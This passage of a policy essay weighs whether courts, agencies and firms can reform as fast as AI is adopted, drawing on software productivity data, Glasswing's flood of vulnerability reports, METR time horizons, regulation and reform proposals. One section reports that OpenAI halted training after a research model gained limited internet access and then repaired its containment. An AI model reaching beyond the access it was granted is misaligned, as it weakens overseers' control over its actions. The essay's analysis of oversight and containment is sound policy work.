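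The company doubled its output by using AI tools and also changing who checks the work, which is a modest institutional reform even if nobody announced it as one. The share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality doesn't seem to have dropped suddenly, but that measure could easily miss faults that take years to cause trouble.

The company was also an unusually favourable place to try this. It put no limit on spending for AI tools, and its monthly bill for one of them rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Adopting AI was associated with about 44 percent more pull requests in code projects started since 2022. In older projects the increase was only about 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. Still, the result is discouraging for tax offices and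 courts that depend on decades-old software.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has used AI to look for security flaws in widely used software. Much of this software is open source and maintained by small groups of people, many of them volunteers. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and released fixes for 629.

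Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a lower figure of 217 flaws fixed, with 4,866 more reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the lower count includes only flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the higher count includes every fix maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report. By the higher count, maintainers had fixed about one in eight reported flaws.

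The lower count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has some commercial interest in the subject. It found that between early September and early November, the number of possible flaws grew by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15. Many of the reports were less than two months old, and patches take time, so the small number of fixes is less damning than it sounds.

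The bottleneck also moved from Anthropic to the maintainers who received its reports. At first Anthropic didn't have enough people to check what its models found. It then sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an outside check, in some cases because they had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, which a huge number of other programs use to transfer data, went through 34 reports and found that 19 described no security flaw and six more were minor. The 94 percent success rate covers only reports that the outside firms had examined, so it doesn't contradict this.

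In October, curl's maintainers stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them publicly. They did this because they had received no extra staff.

### Government agencies and courts

The evidence on public institutions is thinner, and much of it concerns older AI models. In a study cited by He and colleagues, Viktoria Stray and colleagues found no significant change in output among 25 programmers at Norway's labour and welfare agency who started using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate gain.

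In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, to 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 percent of a working day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and reported in August 2025 that it had found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Both findings could be right, because an official who finishes a briefing half an hour early may still have to wait for the same meeting and signature.

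Judges as well as lawyers have had trouble with AI. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told a senator that members of their staff had used AI, and that the drafts had been issued before the usual checks. Wingate then required a second clerk to check every draft and attach copies of the cases it cited. Some of the time AI saved in drafting would therefore go into extra review.

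Lawyers and members of the public can also create more work for institutions by using AI. In a case that reached the High Court in London in 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities one side had cited did not exist. A model can generate a fake precedent in seconds, but a judge or opposing lawyer has to search for it to establish that it doesn't exist.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has had a similar problem with grant applications. One scientist submitted more than 40 in a single round, most of which seemed to be at least partly AI-written. In September 2025 the agency began limiting each lead researcher to six applications a year. The limit protects reviewers, and few scientists had been submitting more than six. But it turns people away, which courts and welfare offices often have no right to do.

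These incidents suggest that an institution can fall behind even without a competitor, because its queue gets longer if the people who deal with it adopt AI and it doesn't change. This would partly fill the gap in premise 1. The incidents don't establish how much AI has added to the overall workload of courts and agencies.

Armies have the opposite difficulty because they can't count on a steady supply of ordinary cases. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that commercial AI works well partly because companies have plenty of data, many chances to practise and a stable legal order. Armies at war have much less of all three. The article predicts that armies that adopt AI will need more formal procedures to make automated decisions workable, and that these procedures may then become too complicated to manage.

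In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on automated missile defence. He argued that military software became reliable because people kept repairing it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam wrote debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. Nobody could make such repairs during a missile attack that might last half an hour. This argument is weaker now that AI can repair some software itself. But offices also depend on work that doesn't appear in any procedure, such as a clerk phoning an applicant about a missing page. A manager who automates only the official steps may not notice this work until it stops.

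### Where tools were enough

Some organizations have gained a lot from AI without reorganizing much. MIT Sloan reports that developers at three technology companies became more productive when given a coding assistant, especially the less experienced ones. Most studies of particular tasks find gains of 15 to 50 percent, according to a review that Demirer and colleagues cite. At the lower end, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support workers resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour with an AI assistant.

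Customer support suits a tool of this kind because one worker usually handles the whole conversation, no other department has to approve the answer, and the customer can tell fairly quickly whether it worked. Tools alone should help most in jobs like this, where the person using the tool also finishes the work and mistakes are easy to spot.

The most striking gains came from the same AI project that overwhelmed other maintainers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. AI found most of the 423. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, though Anthropic has an interest in reporting such gains.

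Mozilla already had paid engineers, a working system for finding bugs and the authority to release its own fixes. It still had to build new software around the model to remove duplicates, sort the findings and track each bug until someone fixed it. The model had to produce a test that triggered the bug, so engineers spent less time on false alarms. Over 100 people contributed code, and the team worked long days for months. Firefox is therefore only partly an example of what tools achieve alone. It is closer to what the Fuzhou shipyard might have been with a reliable budget, because Mozilla's organization was able to use the new tool.

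The comparison with curl is imperfect because curl is a much smaller program and may have had fewer serious flaws left to find. But the two organizations had access to similar AI and got very different results, and their differences in staff and procedures probably explain at least a large part of that gap.

Most employers would welcome a 15 percent gain, but whether it is enough depends on their competitors. These studies compare organizations with their own past or with other human-run organizations, and AI-driven rivals barely exist yet. Premise 2 therefore has good support as a claim about wasted potential but much less as a claim about survival.

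AI could also remove the bottlenecks by taking over the later steps as well as the first. The software company that doubled its output partly did this by letting AI review most of its code. It could make this change within months because its managers had the authority to decide and could reverse a bad change the next day. Courts don't have that freedom, because the law generally reserves judgments for a judge.

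## How fast institutions change and how fast AI advances

Premise 3 says that institutions can restructure in time, so testing it means comparing speeds. People usually compare the speed of AI research with the speed of legislation, and legislation always loses. But a better model in a laboratory puts no pressure on a tax office until somebody puts it to work. It helps to keep three clocks apart:

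- The capability clock measures how fast AI systems get better at tasks.
- The adoption clock measures how fast organizations and individuals put those systems to real use.
- The reform clock measures how fast rules, staffing and structures change.

The gap between adoption and reform decides premise 3. Capability matters because it limits what there is to adopt. Suppose an institution waits *s* years before it starts to reform, the reform takes *r* years, and serious pressure arrives in *a* years. The institution is in time if

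s + r < a

If the pressure is five years away and the reform takes four, leaders can hesitate for only one year. The Qing court hesitated for about forty years. Nobody knows how far away the pressure from AI is, and the time probably differs a lot between a software company and a court of law.

### Chips, agents and long tasks

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by the research group Epoch AI. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold in a year, largely because newer chips run them more efficiently.

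A four-year reform lasts 48 months, or a little over five of these nine-month doublings:

2^(48/9) ≈ 40

If the trend lasted, an agency that began reorganizing today would finish when companies were selling about forty times as much AI computing power each quarter as they do now.

The current pace of AI progress may not last. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth in spending will depend more on outside funding. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

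Even if the trend lasted, competitive pressure would not rise fortyfold, because human-run organizations can rent the same chips. They come under pressure when a rival gets more out of those chips than they do. More computing also helps little where people remain the bottleneck. In the simple version of Demirer and colleagues' software model, output can rise by at most about 26 percent while the human part stays the same. A tenfold increase in AI-assisted work already brings nearly all of that gain, so a fortyfold increase would add almost nothing more.

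A more direct measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

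p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50 percent time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days since 2023. If it doubled about every four months, it would double twelve times during a four-year reform, growing about 4,000-fold. By May, the best models had exceeded the test's range, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

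*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore updated the estimates in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

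The estimated doubling time is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The number of doublings is therefore a poor measure of how much harder the work has become.

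#### How agents do on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people, a lot of background knowledge and unwritten goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish its own researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success rates by type of work ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

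*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these data to argue that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. It converts benchmark scores into METR-style time horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability for the best models of September 1. The comparable figure from OpenAI's internal work is about twelve minutes, which is 133 times shorter.

The comparison isn't quite like for like. A researcher may step in because the plan has changed, people probably hand over harder work as agents improve, and, as Naam also discusses, some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks also more than doubled in seven months, which isn't slow. Still, reliability matters a great deal to an AI-driven organization because its agents have to make many decisions in a row without anyone correcting them. An agent that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the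 time gets through five steps only about a third of the time.

AI capabilities may also be advancing faster than before. METR investigated how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if each speed-up produced the next, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. In that case, today's adoption figures would be a poor guide to the future, and few four-year reforms would finish in time. But the extrapolation assumes that the speed-up keeps compounding, and one year of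 acceleration can't establish that.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the best-known argument that society can adopt AI only so fast, however quickly the technology advances. They use "normal" to mean that people should expect AI to spread through society as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and should treat it as a tool they can control. The word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

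In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer for Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. A new language model is an invention, and a legal research tool built on it is an innovation. Diffusion happens when many firms adopt the tool. A laboratory can speed up invention by buying more chips, but diffusion depends on lawyers learning to use the tool, partners changing how they bill, and insurers deciding what they will cover. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, a point *Lab vs. Life* emphasizes.

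Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing how many people use AI with how much they use it. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but according to an estimate they cite, people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The 2026 figures partly support them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts AI use among Americans at 62 percent in May 2026. Nearly 90 percent of users used it weekly, but about a quarter used it every day, or roughly 15 percent of the population. Two surveys of use at work show a rise towards 50 percent, while a third shows a fall. Senior executives in seven countries expected only modest growth in use over the next three years, with a net 4 percent of firms expecting to go from using no AI to using some.

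These surveys are better at counting users than at measuring how much they rely on AI. A firm counts once whether it uses one chatbot or a thousand agents. The software company in He and colleagues' study would have counted as a user throughout, even as its spending per developer on one AI tool rose about twentyfold.

Some fields have also adopted AI much faster than the essay suggests. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. Six percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose their use. Mathematicians can start using a model without permission and can check the proofs it produces, whereas a hospital has to deal with procurement, patient privacy and liability.

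Individuals who work alone can adopt AI in weeks, while large organizations may need years. This is awkward for courts, benefit offices and funding agencies, because the people who send them paperwork can adopt AI long before the institutions do. The scientist who submitted more than forty grant applications in one round did not need the National Institutes of Health to reorganize first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits also apply mainly to existing organizations. A new firm built around AI has no billing system to redesign and no partners to persuade, so if adoption is slow because established institutions are slow, the new firm has more room to overtake them. But newcomers need customers, licences and trust, and most of the AI-run businesses of late 2026 were losing money. For now, slow adoption gives human institutions time to reform, though the surveys don't measure how much.

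Rules can also slow AI adoption. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, mention a European Commission survey in which firms listed legal barriers such as liability among their main obstacles to using AI. Where the law reserves work for a human judge or doctor, legislators partly control how soon the institution comes under pressure from AI and how soon it reforms. They have much less control over when that pressure reaches a company whose competitors can freely hand their work to AI.

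One year's data can't show whether AI's full effects will take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to readers who adopted their view because one new model, GPT-5, disappointed them. Rejecting their view because of the mathematics figures would be the same mistake.

### Slow rules and fast orders

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The Act imposes duties on companies that make or use high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were supposed to begin in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The Commission had argued for a delay because the technical standards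 companies would need weren't ready. The first of the postponed duties will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law.

Governments moved even more slowly on autonomous weapons, discussing them at the United Nations for 13 years before agreeing, on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so a country that wants to build such weapons can delay the rules.

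The US government acted much faster in June 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. An executive order that month had proposed a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

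The EU also acted quickly when the task was simple, so the difference is not just between a quick United States and a slow Europe. The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. It came into force in late July, and the ban began to apply on December 2, a little over four months later. A ban like this needs no technical standards, and companies don't have to build anything to obey it.

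Congress had already given the Commerce Department the power to control exports, and the department didn't need other countries to agree. It was also dealing with a single company, which could comply by switching something off. The UN talks had none of these advantages, and the high-risk duties require thousands of companies to set up new procedures.

Existing law has shaped fast responses elsewhere too, not always sensibly. Nagar and Eaves describe a 2024 study of deepfakes on American social media, in which platforms took down fakes reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations. The United States had a specific law for copyright complaints but not for privacy complaints, so the platforms could respond quickly only to the harm that legislators had happened to provide for.

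The American order is weak evidence for premise 3, because it did not restructure any institution. It used an old power, export controls, for a new purpose, much as Qing officials gave new guns to old armies. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and they give the government no standard for deciding whether a model is safe to use at home. The order was also hard for outsiders to judge, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release details of its testing arrangements, according to The Information.

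But the case suggests a way to shorten *r*. A government can establish the necessary legal powers and train the staff before it knows exactly what it will need them for, which leaves less to do once the pressure is obvious. Japan's new leaders had troops under the court's command before they abolished the domains.

### Slowing the challenger

The other way for institutions to reform in time is to make *a* larger by slowing AI down. Nineteenth-century reformers could not ask Britain to pause improvements to its navy, but AI developers have started to discuss a slowdown among themselves. By September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, had both said AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that slowing down would be harder than agreeing on it, and *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng,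 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing the industry to accelerate.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's reasoning that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

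A limit needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier that developers base it partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the *N* pieces that actually came next, its perplexity is

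(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave two correct pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been guessing among four equally likely options each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a level that developers agreed not to go below.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The last point seems right, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at running a business without making it better at predicting text. A developer that reached the limit could therefore keep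 improving its agents through it. For human institutions, a better measure would be how much real work an agent can finish unaided, but that is harder to measure, as the dispute over METR's horizons shows.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop when it wants to. But the second lasted eleven days, less than a tenth of one four-month doubling. OpenAI used that time to repair its own containment, and it was too short for a court or ministry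 to do much.

#### Who could enforce a limit

If only one developer keeps to a limit, it loses ground to the others. Even if all the leading American developers kept to it, others would keep catching up. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap is typical and only the leaders were limited, somebody else would reach their level in about half a year, or somewhat later if the followers partly depend on copying them.

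An agreement between developers would also need someone to check compliance. METR's work at Anthropic is encouraging because Anthropic gave outside evaluators detailed access to its internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Inspectors could probably verify a limit confidentially, but rival companies would then have to take the inspectors' word for it.

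Governments could enforce a limit more firmly. Nagar and Eaves report that the United States and China together hold more than 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so two governments could in principle control most frontier training. The US government has already shown it can make a developer withdraw a model. But it would be reluctant to hold its own companies back for long unless China did the same, and each side would want proof that the other was complying. The UN talks on weapons are a discouraging precedent, though far fewer governments would have to agree in this case.

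Even a well-enforced limit would restrict only how capable models become. Organizations would keep finding new uses for the models they already had, and the number of agents could keep growing. Whether that matters depends on how capable a model an AI-driven organization needs. The cafés and online shops that lost money in 2026 suggest that it needs a better model than today's. If so, a limit close to the present level would considerably delay the pressure on human institutions. But Claudius's shop improved partly because Anthropic gave it a better inventory system, and people could keep making such improvements during a pause.

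#### What the time would be for

A pause of *p* years increases *a* by at most *p*. It can also increase *s*, because leaders who feel safer may put off reform. Smith thought a sustained sense of crisis had helped make Japan's reforms possible, and a successful pause would weaken that sense of crisis. Ethiopia had almost forty years to reform after its victory over Italy and used only some of them.

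Most of the time would therefore have to go into work that nobody can rush later. Passing laws, setting technical standards, and training inspectors and judges all take years. Governments also need to know the current state of AI. Nagar and Eaves warn that the technical information many of them receive may be months or even years out of date, and they recommend collecting data on how people use AI. A government that starts gathering this information only when a pause begins will spend much of the pause finding out what to reform.

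The EU's postponement gave companies and standards bodies sixteen more months before the first group of high-risk duties begins, while AI development continued. It will be an early test of whether institutions use extra time well. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, there will be little reason to expect institutions to make better use of a pause in AI development.

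## Proposals for restructuring institutions around AI

Extra time helps only if governments know what they want to rebuild. Proposals that sound alike can also differ greatly in depth. In September 2026 the lower house of Austria's parliament amended the general law on administrative procedure, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The amendment lets agencies help people with applications through chatbots, pay benefits to people who haven't applied, and issue fully automated decisions.

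Adding a chatbot changes only an agency's tools, because the same official still makes the decision using the same form. Paying people who haven't applied changes procedure, because the agency must now find out who qualifies. Fully automating decisions changes authority, because a decision can take effect without an official's approval. Deeper restructuring counts as institutional reform, and a useful test is whether anyone has gained or lost the power to decide, hire, spend or refuse.

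### Hammond's case for reform

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist Samuel Hammond argues that governments can't avoid such changes. Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. Hammond asks readers to imagine cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy, line their walls with lead, or have the government inspect everyone's glasses. They couldn't simply agree not to wear them, because each person would gain by breaking the agreement. Hammond thinks AI will force similar choices.

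Hammond's second essay uses Ronald Coase's theory of why firms exist to explain why this affects the state. A company that buys everything from contractors has to find them, bargain with them and check their work, so it hires employees when that costs less. Governments exist for similar reasons. The neighbours of a polluting factory could in principle negotiate with its owner, but if there are thousands of them, a tax on pollution is cheaper. The size and shape of a government therefore depend partly on the costs of bargaining and monitoring, which AI will change.

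Hammond cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 partly because railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. AI could also enlarge governments by making monitoring easier, but Hammond expects liberal governments to lose ground because private organizations adopt AI faster and face fewer constitutional limits. For example, if AI could detect lies from a person's face, the Fifth Amendment would still protect a suspect from self-incrimination, but an employer could secretly analyse a video of a job applicant, and the law against compulsory lie detector tests would be very hard to enforce.

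In the third essay, Hammond imagines an American government that barely changes. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and more and more disputes go to private arbitrators, whose AI judges rule in an afternoon. AI tax advisers make their clients' affairs too complicated to audit. By the late 2030s many families have left the public schools, and neighbourhoods run their own surveillance. The agencies still exist, but they do less and less. Hammond calls this informed speculation, and the dates shouldn't carry much weight.

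The scenario helps fill the gap in premise 1, because even a court has competitors if people can settle their disputes somewhere else. Hammond's real-world example is taxis. In New York, their share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, as ride-hailing apps used ratings and tracking to replace much of what licensing did. But New York's taxi commission also licenses the apps' drivers, and since 2019 it has set minimum pay for them. The commission kept its role by writing new rules, so the case supports Hammond's call for reform better than his forecast of decline.

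In a later list, *Ninety-five theses on AI*, Hammond calls for "firmware-level" reforms to the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. Firmware is the built-in software that a device's other programs depend on. Hammond also thinks Congress would have to legislate at a pace not seen since Franklin Roosevelt. Extra layers of oversight of the government's own use of AI, Hammond argues, raise the risk of government failure.

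That last thesis is hard to accept as it stands, because oversight also catches mistakes, and people can't switch to another provider when a police force or welfare office makes one. Hammond's essays contain the reply that if public bodies are too slow, private ones will take over, and these don't have to respect people's rights in the same way. This is persuasive for services people can leave, such as schools and civil courts. For policing and welfare, most people would be left with a worse public service or a less accountable one.

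### The narrow corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, take the danger to liberty more seriously. They draw on Acemoglu and Robinson, who think freedom survives only in a narrow corridor where the state is strong enough to protect people and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Outside the corridor is either a "despotic Leviathan," a state nobody can restrain, or an "absent Leviathan," a state that can't keep order or provide basic services. AI as capable as skilled people could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

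AI could lead to despotism by making laws much easier to enforce. In 2022 Tesla recalled its self-driving software because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police officers usually overlook this, but software made every instance visible to the regulator. Many laws are tolerable only because officials enforce them loosely, and a government with enough AI could enforce them all strictly. Bullock and colleagues see one possible benefit in that legislators might finally have to fix bad laws.

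A country could move towards the absent Leviathan, where the state is too weak to govern, if companies and private citizens adopted AI faster than government agencies did. Regulators would lose track of what billions of AI agents were doing for their users, and people would have less reason to obey a state that was no longer useful to them.

The important change inside an agency is that fewer people make the decisions. In a traditional welfare office, caseworkers use their own judgment. When a central system handles the cases instead, the people who control it in effect decide for everyone. Bullock and colleagues call this a system-level bureaucracy and warn that very few people will end up making the decisions unless somebody deliberately designs in decentralized control. Unlawful orders would also be easier to give, because fewer officials could refuse them.

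Decisions made by people or older software aren't always kinder, though. The IRS often audits low-paid workers who claim a particular tax credit, because an old rule-based program can handle their simple returns. Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of these audits. Bullock and colleagues think better AI could also examine the complicated returns of the rich and avoid starting audits over small discrepancies.

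They recommend privacy technology, small local experiments and "hybrid" institutions in which people supervise AI. These proposals are sensible but leave many questions open. An official who approves a thousand recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, which is too little for real supervision. The corridor is also hard to use for choosing between reforms, because nobody can measure its width or a country's position in it. A system that detects tax fraud could look like necessary state capacity to one person and surveillance to another.

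### Civil service, procurement, procedure and courts

Many proposals for public administration come from people who were trying to repair government before AI agents arrived. Pahlka and Greenway (2025) want to make it easier to hire the right people and dismiss the wrong ones, cut accumulated procedure, and give opponents fewer grounds to challenge the government in court. Pahlka (2024) testified to the US Senate that AI could reduce the burden on agencies, but only if they had staff who understood both the old systems and the new technology. Her formula, "more people, less burden," is quite different from using AI to cut staff.

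Job protections and lawsuits cause delay, but the protections stop a new government from replacing officials with loyalists, and lawsuits let citizens challenge unlawful decisions. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes the Trump administration's disruption of the US civil service as without modern precedent. It supports restoring essential protections, but argues that this alone would bring back methods of recruiting and keeping staff that were already badly outdated. The order of reform matters, as it did when the Qing abolished their examinations, because a government that dismisses its experts first may have nobody left who can design the replacement.

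Procurement reform is further along. The US government is rewriting its main purchasing regulation to remove requirements not set by statute, according to ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Federal Acquisition and Technology Overhaul* (2026). In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining Procurement for the AI Era* proposes an Advanced Procurement Agency to bring new technology into public institutions sooner. These reforms change who can sell to the government and how quickly. They mainly make it easier for agencies to adopt tools, which an agency could do without changing who makes its decisions.

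Changes in administrative procedure can matter more than the quality of an AI model. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department that tested a model for finding fake firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results. A rule about who had to act, and by when, would probably have helped more than better software.

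Courts get much less attention in these proposals. Hammond expects overloaded courts to sort disputes by type and lose many to private arbitration, but he doesn't recommend this. A court could do the sorting itself, for example by letting AI propose rulings in small claims while both sides kept the right to a human judge. Public courts publish their reasons and set precedents that other people can rely on. Private arbitration usually does neither, so even if rulings came faster, people outside the dispute would lose that guidance.

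### Competition law, legislatures and computing power

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) worries more about private power than about slow agencies. Carvalho argues that elites accepted public education and other social reforms partly because they needed ordinary people's work, and that they would lose this reason if AI and robots could replace those people. Carvalho considers the worst version of this catastrophic but unlikely, and wants to change political institutions before it becomes clear who would win and lose.

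Competition law comes first. Since the 1970s and 1980s, American regulators have judged mergers mainly by their effect on consumers. Carvalho would return to an older aim, that of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, whose sponsor feared an "autocrat of trade" as much as a king. This would require new measurements. Regulators now commonly use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares:

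HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms that each hold a quarter of the market give an index of 0.25. If two of them merge, the index rises to 0.375, a sign to the regulator that prices may go up.

The index can miss control that extends across industries. In Carvalho's example, an investor buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls 111 companies with a total value of $300 billion (counting the shares they own in one another). The investor's own financial interest, in billions of dollars, is much smaller:

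100 × (0.51 + 0.51² + 0.51³) ≈ 90

If all 111 companies were in different industries, the index wouldn't change in any of them. Carvalho therefore wants regulators to map networks of ownership and supply, and to ask how much of the whole economy one person or organization controls.

Carvalho admits that such a policy could discourage innovation, and expects AI companies to spend heavily on lobbying and lawyers to stop it. Citizens might have to hope that one part of the elite would side with them against another. Nineteenth-century reformers also faced resistance from people who stood to lose, but Carvalho's plan has no equivalent of Japan's army or its bonds for the samurai.

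For legislatures, Carvalho suggests choosing some members by lot, as ancient Athens did for its councils and as many countries still do for juries. Members chosen at random would probably know less, and voters couldn't remove them. But a government has to balance people's conflicting interests as well as be competent. Carvalho thinks the drawbacks are worth accepting because AI can supply expertise, and the greater danger is a legislature that serves a small elite. The proposal's weakness is that inexperienced legislators who relied on AI for advice would depend on the companies that made it, which are the companies Carvalho most wants them to control.

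Bullock and colleagues discuss giving each citizen a "digital twin," an AI model that learns the citizen's political views and reports them to the government on their behalf. Officials could learn much more from these twins than from an election. But somebody would have to choose the twins' training data, and people who left politics to their twins might lose the chance to participate meaningfully.

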